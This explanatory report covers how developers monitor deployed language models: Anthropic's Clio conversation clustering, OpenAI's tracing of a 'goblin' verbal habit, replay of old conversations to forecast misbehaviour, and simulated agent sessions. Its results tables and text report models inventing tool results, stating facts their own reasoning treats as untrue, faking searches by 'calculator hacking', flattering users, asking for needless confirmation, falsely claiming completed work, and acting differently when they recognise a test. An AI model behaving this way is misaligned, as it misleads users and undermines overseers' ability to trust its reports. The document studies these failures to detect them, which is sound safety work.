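Sycophancy was a known risk that OpenAI staff had discussed for some time, and the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. But as with any potential triggering condition, OpenAI lacked a measurement of it. The company has since committed to adding sycophancy tests and to blocking a release on testers' judgement even when the metrics look good. The second commitment is harder to keep, because testers will sometimes object to a harmless change in tone.

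### Clio: grouping conversations that nobody reads

Clio, the system Tamkin and colleagues built at Anthropic, needs no complaint or rating to start from. It processes a sample of conversations in six steps:

1. Extract facets, which are attributes of each conversation. A program counts the turns, and a language model summarises what the user asked for, leaving out private details.
2. Convert each summary into an embedding.
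3. Group the embeddings with k-means, often into thousands of clusters.
4. Have a stronger model read a sample of summaries from each cluster and write a title and description.
5. Arrange the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen broad topics and work down.
6. Filter for privacy, by dropping clusters with too few accounts or conversations and having a model remove any description that still contains private information.

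*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later paper on extracting private information from such descriptions, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum size. The auditing model grades each description from 1 (direct identifiers such as names) to 5 (general details only).

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. At one minute each, people would need about 1,700 hours to read them. The paper reports these checks:

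| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Assigning 19,476 artificial chats to 20 known topics | 94% correct (5% by guessing) |
| The same for 19,488 chats on harmful subjects, with 18 topics | 84% correct |
| Summaries of 200 real conversations, half of them flagged as potentially harmful | 96% accurate, according to human reviewers |
| 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters | About 97% fitted |
| Privacy audit of a run on 5,000 conversations | No cluster with private information |

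These results show that Clio sorts ordinary topics well. They provide little evidence about its recall for unexpected patterns, because nobody planted a rare, unlisted pattern in the data and checked whether an analyst would find it. Clio also runs on Claude, which wrote the artificial chats, so the writing and the sorting may share weaknesses.

Better evidence comes from the problems Anthropic's staff found without looking for them. In one large cluster, many accounts requested search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. Other clusters revealed a network that used one complex prompt to generate sexual role-play, and accounts reselling access to Claude.

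Clio also helped Anthropic find errors in its safety classifiers. Staff compared how often the classifiers flagged each cluster of conversations with how concerning another model rated it. The classifiers wrongly flagged CV advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

Most of these findings concern what users did or what the classifiers missed, not mistakes in Claude's replies. This is partly because Clio grouped conversations by the task the user requested. To find faulty replies, an analyst would need a facet that describes the reply. Anthropic also ran Clio after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024. The paper reports that the results helped staff refine safety measures, but doesn't name an unexpected failure.

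Rare failures are also hard to find. In a sample of a million conversations, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations appears about ten times, so a minimum cluster size of 50 would hide it. Anthropic drops the minimum for safety investigations, and only a few authorised staff can view those results and trace them to accounts. Even then, k-means would probably place the ten conversations in a larger cluster. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is no use for finding rare patterns.

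They also warn that the privacy filtering could fail at several steps at once, because language models do much of it. *CLIOPATRA* and *CanaryBench* (2026), a stress test for leaks in cluster summaries, both examine that risk.

### Tracing goblins to their source

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a search that started from the model's wording, a close parallel to naming a triggering condition. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff checked it for verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 percent, though this didn't alarm them at the time.

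The habit grew with GPT-5.4. Staff compared parts of the traffic and found that the optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of replies but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per reply as in the rest of the traffic. The team then compared training outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy style favoured outputs with those words in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

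"Nerdy", like "steam from a manhole", was too narrow a name for the condition. During training, mentions of the words rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without the Nerdy instruction as in replies with it. Some model-written replies had also become training examples, which can create a feedback loop. GPT-5.5, which had started training before the team found the cause, used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy setting.

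Staff could count mentions of goblins with a word search. No keyword identifies flattery, so a similar investigation would need a model or a person to grade every reply.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

All these failures reached users first. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way for OpenAI to find them earlier:

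1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Fix the list and the grading instructions, and use the measured rates as forecasts.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare.

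Like shadow mode, this method keeps the new model's output away from users, but it can't reveal behavior that builds up over a conversation, because the old model wrote the earlier replies. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Its baseline was a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the categories that both methods covered, 13 comparisons showed an actual change by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these (92 percent), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54 percent). Across all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, replay was correct in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

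OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. The spread is wide, as these forecasts for GPT-5.4 show, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
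| Presents facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encourages emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the last three rows, the method forecast a drop from the previous model's rate, but the rate rose. The method underestimated the rate of emotional reliance, one of the categories closest to the GPT-4o episode, by a factor of three.

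Williams and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses. The data did not support the main one, that replay would beat the assumption that nothing changes between models. Replay's advantage over difficult prompts had a p-value of 0.047, but the researchers don't treat that result as confirmatory because they had corrected an error after seeing the outcomes.

The last row of the table, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, is the unexpected behaviour that the method found. It appeared with GPT-5.1, and a user who gets the right sum has little reason to complain. A later audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 release surfaced the behaviour, so the method would have found it before launch. This is encouraging, but it is one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, the method underestimated the rate of the same behaviour 21-fold.

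Much of the error in the worst cases came from differences between the simulation and the real service. When the researchers excluded these differences from the calculation, the largest error was a factor of about 2.5. They had generated the replies with software that differed from the live product's, and say they have since fixed this.

The audit of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Assuming that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times, this rules out new kinds that occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. Even if each of the 500 million weekly users of 2025 received only one reply a week, a behaviour just below that limit could have occurred 14,000 times a week.

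Replay does help with a problem carmakers don't have, which is that a language model may recognise a test and behave differently. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 percent of real ones and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9 percent or more for traditional evaluations.

The grading is a weaker point because GPT-5 graded the replies of its own successors and may share their blind spots, as offboard detectors do with onboard ones. Grading for some categories also depends on the model's written reasoning, which would stop being useful evidence if future models reasoned less openly.

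### Agents and their tools

OpenAI took 120,000 sessions in which employees had used GPT-5.4 as a coding agent and replayed them with GPT-5.5. Another language model imitated the tools, because an agent's next step depends on files, websites and databases that have changed since the original session. An unreleased model with access to the live versions could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

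The imitation worked much better when the simulating model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access. A checking model received a real and a simulated ending and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 49.5 percent of the time when the simulating model had these aids, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, and 11.6 percent of the time without them. The checker was itself built on GPT-5.4, so a different kind of checker might still spot differences.

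Companies that build on such models face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents in simulated conversations before release, then checks them with real customers. Running 100 simulated conversations takes under ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls. In the simulations, tools that change something, such as an account, return made-up responses, so the tests can't show what the agent would do to the bank's real records.

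Developers have also begun to judge an agent's whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI described pausing internal use of a new long-running model after several incidents. It then monitored entire sessions and turned the observed failures into tests. It reports that models that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in use. Like a library of old clips, though, tests built from past incidents don't cover failures that nobody has seen yet.

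### Conversations outside the search

Contracts and privacy settings remove large parts of the traffic before any of these searches begins.

| Search | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Clio, published usage results | Free and Pro users of Claude.ai | Team, Enterprise and all API customers, whose own software calls the model |
| Clio, safety investigations | The same users and some API traffic | Certain accounts, including trusted organisations whose contracts rule out retention |
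| OpenAI's replay study of ChatGPT | Users who let the company use their data to improve models | Temporary Chats, Enterprise, API and coding-agent traffic, employees, and chats with attachments |

A larger sample can't reveal failures in traffic it excludes, just as a fleet can't reveal failures on roads where it never drives. Suppose a model invents refund rules only when a shop's instructions are 20 pages long. Such instructions arrive mostly through the API, so neither Clio's published results nor OpenAI's replay study would include them. The shop could search its own logs, but those would contain only its own cases.

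Deleting conversations limits the search, just as short retention periods do for vehicle clips. Consent also biases the sample, because people who discuss a crisis or an illness are probably more likely to use a temporary chat or opt out of data use, and a sycophantic reply could do the most harm in those conversations.

Researchers outside the companies have even less data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT models. The replay was useful even though the conversations were two to three years old. It reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a similar rate to real use, and forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average.

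The errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as false claims of completed work. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and few resembled the long sessions agents run. Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to check newer public collections, gathered with consent, against their private data.
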